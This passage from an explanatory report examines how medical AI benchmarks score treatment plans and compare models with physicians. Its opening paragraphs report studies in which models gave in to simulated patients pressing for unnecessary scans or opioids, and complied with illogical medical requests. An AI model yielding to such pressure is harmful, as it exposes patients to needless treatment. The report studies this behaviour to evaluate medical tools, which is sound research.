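The patients used five tactics, such as describing their fears, mentioning a friend who got the treatment, or citing a supposed study. All five had similar success rates, between 35.1% and 39.3%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models resisted opioids more than scans because the dangers of addiction and overdose are prominent in their training text. The harms of an unnecessary scan, such as radiation and follow-up tests for harmless abnormalities, are less obvious.

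Real patients seldom push this hard, and each request involved only one case, so the percentages do not estimate how often models give in to ordinary users. But models may also give in without repeated pressure. Peng and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which even the most advanced models complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests at the first attempt. *MedPRESS* (2026), another test of patient pressure, notes that people often have these conversations without a clinician supervising.

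Peng and colleagues also had no comparison conversations in which a patient described the same symptoms without asking for anything. Every simulated patient pressed for the treatment, so the overall rates can't show whether the pressure changed the recommendations or some models would have ordered the scan anyway. In one conversation, pressure does seem to have had an effect, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first cited the evidence against a scan and then ordered it by the third exchange.

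*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which studies diagnosis, includes the missing comparison between simulated patients who insist on a belief about their illness and patients with the same symptoms who state no belief. The insistent patients describe their symptoms at the start and then only repeat the belief. Changing a diagnosis may be reasonable when a patient reports a new symptom, but these repetitions give the model no new evidence about the illness.

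Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model tested in both Basu's study and the one by Peng and colleagues. It never gave in to a request for unnecessary treatment, and its ratings moved in the expected direction for six of the eight preferences. This is some evidence that a model can resist pressure without ignoring what patients want, although Basu's study used only two cases.

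## How is a treatment-planning benchmark built?

Basu tested each model with 12 preferences but only two patients, which is too few to show how good a model's advice is in general. To measure that, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone can test a new model the same way. The same advice can look safe or dangerous depending on the builders' decisions about where the cases come from, what counts as a right answer, how the model gives its answer, who grades it, and how to combine the grades.

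### Where the cases come from

The easiest way to get a case is to invent one. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) used software to generate health records for 366 invented patients, with diagnoses, medicines, allergies and test results over time. Each patient has a reason for seeing the doctor, such as asthma or depression, and an aim, such as getting a diagnosis or advice on treatment. Invented patients have no privacy to protect, and the builders can make as many as they like. But a generated record contains only the kinds of complication its software can produce, and MedPI's records have no doctors' notes.

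OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company generated some synthetically and got others from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model mishandles 40% of ordinary questions. A 2026 version, HealthBench Professional, uses real chats between clinicians and models.

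Real cases are harder to get, but they can test how a model handles missing information, which invented cases often don't. Anyone who writes a test case about our 78-year-old woman knows that the ibuprofen is the trap and will mention it, whereas her own doctor, writing to a specialist for advice, might leave it out. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of physicians with AI systems rely on simulated patients and neatly structured cases, so they do not establish that the systems are safe in real care. For this reason, NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, starts from real consultations.

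### Four kinds of answer key

Imagine that a model advises the woman against an anticoagulant because she dreads a bleed. Its mark depends on the answer key.

The easiest answer key to obtain is the treatment the patient actually received, since it is already in the record. But this key treats every habit and oversight of the original doctor as correct. A model that leaves out apixaban is marked wrong if the doctor prescribed it, but right if the doctor forgot to prescribe anything. MYCIN's testers avoided this problem by having outside specialists grade the original doctors' prescriptions along with all the others.

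A guideline is easier to defend as an answer key because it usually rests on trials and anyone can look it up. By that key, the model's answer would be wrong, since the woman's stroke risk is high enough for guidelines to recommend treatment. But a guideline may leave out her fear of bleeding or a contraindication that doctors check at the bedside. In the intensive-care study by Lu and colleagues, physicians disagreed with several recommendations that followed the guidelines.

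An expert panel can take this particular patient's fear into account, but panels are expensive, and a second panel might decide differently. If the answer key records only the panel's final choice, a model loses points for recommending any acceptable alternative. A model can also score well by always giving the panel's most common answer, such as "catheter" for the Berlin heart-valve patients.

The fourth option is a rubric in which experts rate each action on a long list of those a doctor might take for the patient. They could rate both "start apixaban" and "hold off for now and discuss it again in a month" as acceptable. The rubric can also separate errors of omission from errors of commission and record how serious each would be. However, it doesn't cover actions that nobody thought to list, and it is easier to apply to the parts of a plan than to the whole, which matters when two drugs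 are safe separately but not together.

### Getting an answer and grading it

Most treatment-planning benchmarks have the model write its own answer, because a doctor planning treatment does not start with a list of options. RxQA, Google's test of drug knowledge, instead uses multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark instantly.

MedPI has the model interview a patient played by a second language model, which uses events from the generated record as memories and decides what to reveal and what to withhold. After each message from the model being tested, the software updates the patient's mood on 27 emotions, including anxiety, relief and boredom. The conversation can run to 50 messages. This set-up can test whether a model asks our patient what she buys at the supermarket. In HealthBench, the model writes only the next reply in a conversation. In NOHARM, it reads one case and writes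 one plan, so it cannot ask for more information.

Grading free-text answers requires a person or a model that can read them. Nine models had 7,097 conversations with MedPI's patients, and the scoring scheme has 105 dimensions, such as medication safety and clarity. That is far too much for physicians to grade, so Fajardo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. For each group of dimensions, one model writes an imaginary committee discussion of the conversation, and another then scores each dimension from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary). OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

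These benchmarks also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and a model may give higher scores to answers written like its own when grading. The effect can't have been overwhelming in MedPI, because the Gemini graders gave OpenAI's models the top scores in most areas.

The last step is to combine the grades into an overall score, which can be misleading when given as a percentage. Fajardo and colleagues convert their four-point scale to a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5, released in 2025, averaged between 60% and 70% on core medical competence and on patient safety. Those averages correspond to roughly 3 out of 4 on the original scale, not to the percentage of patients who got safe advice.

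HealthBench has 48,562 physician-written criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each is worth a number of points, which are negative for things a good answer should avoid, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. A model can therefore make up for a missed danger by communicating well. The choice of conversations and criteria matters even more, as these 2025 results from OpenAI show:

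| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |

The Hard version keeps only challenging conversations, while the Consensus version keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated. As a result, GPT-4o failed completely on the Hard version but did very well on the Consensus version. It trailed o3 by only four points on the Consensus version, which therefore leaves little room to tell good models apart.

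Newer models have done better. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard* ranked six models on that benchmark in mid-2026, and Meta's Muse Spark scored highest, at 42.8%. In November, the medical publisher Medscape announced that its Clarus model scored 85.0% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 69.2% for the best published rival, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*.

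### From 16,399 consultations to 100 cases

NOHARM tests treatment planning more directly than the other two. It is built from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record, without seeing the patient.

Wu and colleagues began with 16,399 consultations and narrowed them to 4,356 from Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians sampled these at random and picked 149 cases with enough detail and clinical importance. Specialists then reviewed these, and a case was included only if all its reviewers approved both the case and the recommendations. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and infectious diseases.

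The cases are edited versions of real consultations and keep much of their messiness. To protect patients' identities, physicians changed details that did not affect the medical question, such as ages, test results and medication lists. In 61% of cases, the specialists also made small changes, such as supplying a missing fact or adding an acceptable alternative treatment. These changes made the cases fairer to grade but a little tidier than those a specialist would really receive.

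To list the possible actions, the researchers next had eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, suggest good and bad actions for every case. This produced 17,278 suggestions, many of them near-duplicates such as "order HIV blood test" and "order HIV screen". A physician merged the duplicates with the help of two models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case.

Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each action, producing 12,747 ratings in total. They used a nine-point scale that combines whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm with how much harm a mistake could do.

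| Rating | What the model should do | Severity of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend it | Severe |
| 8 | Recommend it | Moderate |
| 7 | Recommend it | Mild |
| 4–6 | Either | None |
| 3 | Not recommend it | Mild |
| 2 | Not recommend it | Moderate |
| 1 | Not recommend it | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe. If two of them give an action a 9 and the third gives it an 8, leaving it out is a moderate error. This rule prevents one unusually alarmed physician from making an error count as severe, but it also means that some errors are not counted as severe even though two of the three physicians consider them so.

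Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. That figure counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe. Under a stricter measure, which requires all three ratings to be identical or only one to differ by a single point, agreement was 84%.

To grade a plan, one language model picks out the plan's recommended actions and matches them to the rubric, and a second model checks the matches. The revised benchmark uses two Gemini models for this. On 1,410 decisions that three physicians had also graded, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.80 between the software and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians.

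### Scoring one answer by hand

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a small example. A doctor writes that our patient is 78, has atrial fibrillation and weak kidneys, takes ibuprofen for arthritis, and has agreed to start an anticoagulant. A model replies: "Start apixaban 5 mg twice a day and repeat the kidney test in three months." Here is a short rubric for her, with made-up ratings:

| Action | Three ratings | Severity of an error | In the answer? |
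|---|---|---|---|
| Start apixaban 5 mg twice a day | 9, 9, 9 | Severe | Yes |
| Stop ibuprofen tablets | 9, 9, 8 | Moderate | No |
| Repeat the kidney test within three months | 8, 8, 8 | Moderate | Yes |
| Offer paracetamol for the pain | 7, 7, 7 | Mild | No |
| Add aspirin | 2, 2, 2 | Moderate | No |

The model has made two errors, both omissions. The December 2025 version of NOHARM scores them with this formula:

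case safety = 1 − min(total weighted harm, severe weight) / severe weight

A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 5 and a severe one 25. Missing the ibuprofen is a moderate error and missing the paracetamol is a mild one, so the total is 6 and the case safety is 1 − 6/25 = 0.76.

If the third physician had also given "stop ibuprofen tablets" a 9, leaving it out would be a severe error. The total would be 26, which the formula caps at 25, so this one-point change by one rater would lower the case safety from 0.76 to zero. Because of the cap, once a plan contains a severe error, further errors don't lower its score.

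The revised version replaces this with a score called F1, which combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Both use severity weights, which are now 1, 8 and 24. The answer contains nothing inappropriate, so its precision is 1. It covers apixaban and the kidney test, worth 24 + 8 = 32, out of a possible 24 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 41, so its recall is 0.78. Then

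F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.78 / 1.78 = 0.88

With the stricter third rater, recall would fall to 32/57, or 0.56, and F1 under the new formula to 0.72, while the old formula would give the same answer a score of 0. Someone choosing a tool for a clinic should look first at how often it makes severe errors, which the revised version reports separately, because an answer can have a respectable F1 and still contain a severe error.

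Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of models. The weights are not estimates of how much worse one harm is than another.

A plan gets half credit if it names the right drug but differs from the rubric on dose or duration. That may be fair when the difference is small, but a tenfold overdose could also get half credit unless the rubric lists it separately as a harmful action.

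### What the two versions found

The December version tested 31 models. The revision, available by July 2026, focuses on 20 recent models and four clinical tools that use retrieval.

| | December 2025 | Revised, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential for severe harm, worst model | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | Over 80% |
| Severe errors from recommending nothing | 29 in 100 cases | In 37% of cases |
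| Main score | Case safety | Severity-weighted F1 |

The first row does not show that models got worse. An answer that recommends nothing was the same in July and December but had a worse result in the revision, so the scoring or the cases must have changed. The two versions also tested different models.

In the revised version, recommending nothing was potentially more harmful than following any of the models. Doing better than no recommendation is a low standard, but it matters for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. Ten generalist physicians also took the December test, and the best models outscored them on safety by an average of 9.7 percentage points. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that the best models still made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40, compared with 29 for recommending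 nothing.

In the revision, the safest system risked severe harm in only 2.9% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, and as a group they beat the four best general-purpose models. Part of their lead may come from the instructions their developers wrote. When the researchers added a prompt calling for a complete plan, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already had careful instructions. But instructions can't fully explain the lead, because the clinical tools stayed ahead under every prompt.

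The revision also tests whether models are consistent. For each case, specialists picked ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the recommendations. Every model did worse on these variants, but the clinical tools declined less than the others. The same kind of paired testing revealed the influence of drug advertisements.

ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, publishes new results on its public *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. According to the leaderboard, developers give ARISE access to their model, software runs the cases, and people review the results before publication. About 70% of the cases are private, so nobody can train a model on them. To check that this works, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on the public cases and gave a larger one the answers in its prompt. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases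 but not on the private ones, and none of the other systems tested showed that pattern.

Companies now use the leaderboard for marketing. AMBOSS, a medical reference company, advertised its first place in the December version. In July, Mullie (2026) announced in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that Doximity's tool had beaten OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On November 29, Medscape announced a score of 88.6% for Clarus, compared with 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0% for the three best published rivals. The order is a weak guide for buyers, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools in how often they risked severe harm.

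### Restraint and omission

If most severe errors are omissions, a model could reduce them by recommending everything. The December version therefore also measured restraint, or how sparingly a model makes recommendations. Safety was highest at moderate restraint. Models that recommended very freely included more harmful actions, while the most sparing ones left out too much of what patients needed.

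Most current models tend to include too little in their plans. In the revision, nearly all of them had lower recall than precision, and the prompt for completeness helped the general-purpose models. A developer who wants a higher score should therefore usually make the plans fuller.

But the scoring barely penalizes padding. If the model had also ordered a brain scan for our patient, and the physicians had rated it 5, the scan would count as a third of a mild error and lower her plan's precision from 1 to 0.99. In a real clinic, she would spend a morning at the hospital and might then need follow-up for a harmless spot on the image. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, so the scan's cost doesn't affect the score. A busy doctor is also more likely to miss the line about ibuprofen in a long plan. When Wu and colleagues tried penalizing long answers, the ranking hardly changed.

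Some of the omissions are also less alarming than they sound. Many concern counseling and follow-up, which a model may leave to the doctor who asked the question, and the graders often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. The researchers argue that the real mistake in such cases would be for a doctor to treat the plan as complete. This defense is fair when the reader is a doctor, but a patient at home is less likely to know what advice the model left for someone else to give.

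Every benchmark has to weigh doing too little against doing too much, and some make the weighting explicit. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests a single decision, whether a patient needs prompt attention, on 900 synthetic patients, and deducts seven points for each seriously ill patient a model misses. In the company's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, Claude Opus 5.5 comes first with 73.5 points, but its lead over the next four models, including GPT-6 Astra, is too small to be reliable. Llama 3.1 8B comes last with −116.6, a lower score than it would have earned by flagging every patient. A lower penalty for missed patients would favor models that raise fewer alarms, and the best choice for an emergency line may not be the best for a routine clinic.

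### Harm that nobody observed

All of NOHARM's consultations came from one academic medical center, and most of its raters work at such centers. Specialists there may order tests that a rural clinic does not have, so the rubric could penalize a sensible plan for that clinic because it omits them. The consultations are also all outpatient and mostly about puzzling but non-urgent problems, so the results may not apply to hospital wards, where patients are sicker, or to simple primary care visits, where there is less to get wrong. Because the builders chose cases for their clinical importance, the rate of severe errors on the benchmark is not the rate to expect on everyday questions.

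Using models to draft the list of actions can leave gaps in the scoring, because precision counts only recommendations that match something on the list. If a new model proposes a treatment that none of the original eight models suggested, its score may not change, whether the treatment is dangerous or unusually good. The specialists' review of the cases reduces this risk, but the risk will grow as newer models produce plans that differ more from those of 2025.

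NOHARM also scores most actions separately. The raters could link some of them, for example by marking two antibiotics as equivalent so that a model needs to recommend only one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring simplifies how decisions depend on one another in real care. For our patient, a rubric might give separate credit for prescribing apixaban and for stopping ibuprofen, but this would understate the danger of doing the first without the second.

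Finally, no patient followed any of these plans. A severe error is an action or omission that three physicians believed could do severe harm. The worst model's 24.6% therefore measures potential harm, not the share of patients it would injure. A doctor might notice the missing test, and many errors that went unnoticed would do no harm. For example, a rubric could count a severe error for every woman like ours who wasn't given an anticoagulant, though most of them would get through a year without a stroke.

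## Are models worse at treatment than at diagnosis?

According to Liévin and colleagues, language models have generally done less well on management than on diagnosis, relative to humans. But published estimates of the gap vary widely, and in one comparison with doctors the gap was reversed. Much of the variation comes from differences in how much information the models receive and how researchers mark the answers.

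### A gap of 59 points or eight

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedR-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,453 case reports, which are articles by doctors about a single patient. GPT-4o rewrote the reports as structured cases, of which 957 test diagnosis and 496 test treatment. The study tested five models released between November 2024 and January 2025.

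When given all the test results, every model diagnosed more than 80% of the cases correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 89.8%. In the treatment cases, the models received the full record, including the correct diagnosis, but the best two gave an acceptable match to the reported treatment in only about 31% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59 percentage points lower on treatment than on diagnosis.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first picks the diseases that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), then chooses tests, names the final diagnosis and plans the treatment. It must select all the correct options at each stage.

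The models did best on the final diagnosis. All of them got it right more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. Accuracy on management questions was about eight percentage points lower. Both studies therefore found that once models have the facts of a case, they diagnose more reliably than they plan treatment, but the size of the gap differed between the studies.

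The weakest stage was the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. Any imperfect answer counted as a failure, so a model that picked four of five correct diseases failed. Average accuracy, which evidently gives partial credit, was only 13 points lower for the differential than for management. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. The strict marking could also explain part of this pattern, because a long list offers more chances for a mistake than a single diagnosis does.

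They also combine the five types of question into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They plot a model's five accuracies on a radar chart and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. With the accuracies in chart order as a₁ to a₅, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that scores 90% on everything gets 0.81. Grok 4's top score of 0.78 is what a model with about 88% accuracy on everything would get. It does not mean that Grok 4 answered 78% of questions correctly. The researchers turned off optional reasoning settings and web search, so the models might do better in normal use. The models might also have seen the cases in training, since the MSD Manual publishes them online.

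### How much the model knows

In MedR-Bench, diagnostic accuracy depended strongly on how much information the model had. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 71.8% of cases correctly when it started with the patient's history and physical examination and could request tests once. It diagnosed 76.2% correctly when it could request tests over several rounds, and 89.8% when it was given every result.

The models were poor at choosing tests. Even the best requested only 44% of the tests that the patients' doctors had ordered. Further rounds did not help, partly because models kept requesting results they already had or that the case did not include. Choosing tests is part of management, so some of the wrong diagnoses may have resulted from management errors.

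Doctors' diagnoses also depend on how much information they have. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, with two senior doctors on 76 emergency patients in Boston. Using what the hospital knew when patients arrived, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, and the doctors did so in 55% and 50%. By the time the patients were admitted to a ward or intensive care, these figures had risen to 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the doctors.

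This helps explain why management looked relatively strong in the study by Rao and colleagues. The models gave the differential diagnosis early, with few facts, and answered the management questions near the end. They also received the next set of facts even if their earlier answers were wrong. In practice, a doctor who misses a disease at the start may never order the test that would reveal it.

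But missing information can't explain the low treatment scores on MedR-Bench, where the models had the whole record. Even with that record, DeepSeek-R1 did far worse at matching patients' treatment than at diagnosing patients from incomplete information.

### How many answers count as right

Differences in marking are a more likely explanation. In the MSD Manual cases, the model only has to recognize the right treatment on a list. In MedR-Bench, the model writes its own plan, and GPT-4o compares it with the treatment in the case report. Because a disease can have several good treatments, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o search the web before judging. But the published treatment was still the reference, and doctors often write case reports because something about the patient or the treatment was unusual, so a model that recommended the standard treatment could be marked wrong.

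Most models' reasoning on the treatment cases was also accurate, with more than 95% of the steps that contributed something agreeing with medical sources. A 31% score with so few false statements suggests that many of the plans marked wrong were reasonable alternatives, although a model can still reason from true statements to a bad plan.

*TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think so. It describes a treatment-planning system built on DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that scored 31%. One copy of the model drafts a plan, and another scores and comments on its accuracy, completeness and safety. The first copy then writes a new draft using the comments on its best earlier attempts, for up to ten rounds. Medical experts compared the system's plans with physicians' plans for 35 published cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the system's in 86% of comparisons.

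The revision rounds probably explain only part of this difference. They raised DeepSeek-R1's score on treatment-related HealthBench conversations from 42.9% to 48.9%. The bigger change is that the experts could reward a plan that differed from the physician's. The experts may also have rewarded thoroughness, since TheraAgent won 71% of comparisons on completeness but only 51% on controlling harm.

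Some of the gap is probably real. On MedR-Bench, diagnosis scores changed little for rare diseases, but DeepSeek-R1's treatment score fell from 30.5% overall to 27.3% on rare diseases. This would be expected if the training data contained less about treating these diseases, although the difference amounts to only about five of the 165 rare cases. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on the HealthBench treatment conversations, compared with the 32.0% OpenAI reported for the whole benchmark. This comparison is rough because different teams ran the two tests and the treatment set covers only four specialties.

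### The same five cases, before and after o1

The trial by Goh and colleagues shows that doctors also find management questions harder, as we would expect if these questions are simply harder to score well on.

The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, with 92 American physicians and five written cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as the reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour, received each case in sections, and could not change earlier answers. For each case, five experts had agreed on a rubric that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. No one was likely to give all of those answers, so a score of 40% can't be read as a pass or a fail.

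Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it averaged 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians who used GPT-4 did no better than the model alone, which averaged 43.7%. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it.

Physicians did worse on management than on diagnosis, both with and without GPT-4. Those without it scored 45.8% on the diagnosis questions and 33.4% on the management questions. Those with it scored 56.8% and 40.5%. GPT-4 helped with both, but if anything it helped more with diagnosis.

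The scoring deducted no points for wrong answers, so a physician could only gain by pasting in a long list of suggestions. The published version of the trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, checked whether longer responses scored higher. Each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. Adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7, which was still statistically significant. The graders also rated 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it as potentially causing severe harm. GPT-4 therefore seems to have made the responses fuller without noticeably changing their safety.

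Brodeur and colleagues later gave the five cases to o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September 2024. They also gave it six diagnostic cases that an earlier group of physicians had answered. These are the median scores:

| | Diagnosis, six cases | Management, five cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 34% |

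GPT-4 scored 50 points lower on management than on diagnosis, but physicians with their usual resources also had a 40-point gap. The diagnosis and management scores came from different physicians and rubrics, so they are not strictly comparable, but physicians shared most of GPT-4's apparent weakness at management. o1-preview scored only eight points lower on management than on diagnosis. Its lead over the physicians was larger on management than on diagnosis, where the differences were not statistically significant.

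A jump from 42% to 89% in one generation of models deserves some suspicion. Memorization is unlikely, because the researchers adapted the cases for the trial and o1-preview's training data ends in October 2023, according to the preprint of the *Science* paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). Longer answers may again have raised the scores, but at the rate found in the trial, they would have to be more than 15,000 characters longer per case, or roughly 2,500 words, to explain the whole jump. The graders may also have been more generous. Two physicians who had not graded the original trial marked o1-preview's answers, and they had no new human answers to mark alongside them.

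Five cases are also very few, and they are the study's only direct test of management as a whole. Press coverage concentrated on the emergency patients. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that this part tested second opinions on diagnosis and nobody was managing patients in real time. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, likewise describes it as a validation of diagnostic performance in Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026). The management result may well be right, but it is supported by much less evidence than the diagnostic result.

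### AMIE's three visits

Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE, the Google system from the RxQA drug test, with doctors in a much larger study published in *Nature* in June 2026. They wrote 100 scenarios, each with three visits, and added new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment between visits. Patient actors went through every scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, in random order. Three specialists then rated each plan without knowing who had written it.

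AMIE has two agents because a patient in a chat expects a reply within seconds, but a careful plan takes longer. The dialogue agent talks to the patient. Before each reply, it decides what to ask or answer, then drafts and revises its message. It also keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of likely diagnoses and the current plan, which all carry over to the next visit.

The management agent can take up to a minute to produce the plan. It searches for relevant guidelines, reads them, writes four draft plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation. If our patient mentioned at her second visit that she buys ibuprofen at the supermarket, the dialogue agent would add this to her summary, and the management agent could revise the plan for her anticoagulant.

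The specialists rated AMIE's plans higher at every visit:

| Specialists' rating | AMIE, visits 1 / 2 / 3 | Physicians, visits 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% / 96% / 98% | 72% / 80% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 90% / 94% | 66% / 62% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 95% / 95% | 62% / 65% / 67% |

Many of the physicians' plans probably scored low because they were vague or incomplete rather than harmful. At the second visit, specialists called the physicians' treatments appropriate in only 62% of cases, but the physicians avoided inappropriate treatments in 91%, against 99% for AMIE. AMIE names the drug, dose and duration, whereas a busy doctor may write "start an antibiotic" and settle the details when filling in the prescription. In a real clinic, the prescribing software would also prompt for those details and a pharmacist might check them,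 but the study had neither.

The specialists and the actors also rated the consultations on features such as monitoring the plan and building a relationship, which are similar to those on Cook and colleagues' list. For a typical feature, AMIE received the higher rating in 47% of cases and the physicians in 7%, with ties in about half.

The test suited AMIE. The researchers based the scenarios on British guidance and gave them definite answers, which left out much of what makes management difficult. AMIE's management agent is designed to read guidelines, while the physicians worked in Canada and India and may not have known the British ones well, though they could consult them for as long as they liked after each chat. The patients were actors with prepared stories and no long medical records, and the physicians could not see or hear them.

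The visits took place only a day or two apart, even when the scenario covered months. This helped the physicians, who had less time to forget the patient. Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE is not ready for real care.

AMIE's underlying model dates from 2024, and newer models may not need such an elaborate design. Adding the dialogue agent's extra steps to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to little or no improvement in simulated conversations, as scored by an automated grader.

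### Nurses' questions in Kenya

Most of these comparisons use cases written by specialists in rich countries. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) based its cases on situations that 145 Kenyan nurses had described. Five models from 2025 and 51 Kenyan medical graduates answered as if advising the nurse. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers to 507 of the cases on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing the source of each answer.

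The models scored higher than the clinicians on nearly every measure that bears on treatment. The clinicians averaged 2.86 for agreement with guidelines, and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The clinicians' lowest score, 2.58, was for leaving out critical information, and the models scored 4.16 to 4.68 on the same measure. The clinicians averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68 for how severe the harm would be if a nurse followed the advice, with higher scores meaning less harm. The models also matched or beat the clinicians at allowing for local resources and culture, where one might have expected them to fail.

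Inexperience and the test conditions probably lowered the clinicians' scores. More than half had less than a year's experience. They wrote by hand in a workshop, for 10 to 15 minutes per case, and did not know what the raters would look for. A model that types several tidy paragraphs has an advantage on completeness. But the researchers removed 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers beforehand, which helped the clinicians. New graduates also do much of the front-line work in Kenyan clinics, so they are a fair comparison for a tool meant for those clinics. The ratings cover each answer as a whole, so they can't show whether the models' lead was larger for diagnosis or for treatment.

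### Right diagnosis, unfinished work

The models in all these comparisons with doctors are now at least a year old. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. Within 32 turns, the model interviews a patient played by another language model, looks up records, orders tests, makes referrals and enters a diagnosis. To pass a typical case, it must ask four required questions, take five required actions, respect any limits on its actions and get the diagnosis right. The benchmark covers the steps around a diagnosis more than the choice of drug, so it tests management only in the broad sense.

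| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions taken | Required questions asked, average | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 66.4% | 12.9% | 79.5% | 3.9% |

A model can get most individual steps right and still leave most consultations unfinished. This makes the gap between 90.7% and 29.4% less surprising, although it looks as large as the one on MedR-Bench. If a model takes each of five required actions 85% of the time, and the misses are independent, it will take all five in 0.85⁵, or 44%, of cases, which matches Claude Opus 5's score for required actions. If it asks each of four required questions 90% of the time, it will ask all four in 66% of cases. Multiplying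 44% and 66% by Claude Opus 5's 90.7% for diagnosis gives about 26%, close to its actual pass rate.

Newer models are better at both diagnosis and treatment. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5, correct diagnoses rose by 24 points and completed sets of actions by 31. The limit on steps accounts for only a small part of the remaining failures. On a sample of 50 cases, removing it raised the pass rate from 34% to 38% for Claude Opus 5 and from 28% to 36% for GPT-6 Astra.

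The benchmark also shows that access to more information helps a model only if it can collect that information. Fang and colleagues compared diagnosis after a conversation with diagnosis from a written summary of the patient's complaint, history, medicines and allergies. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher after the conversation, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 34.5 points lower.

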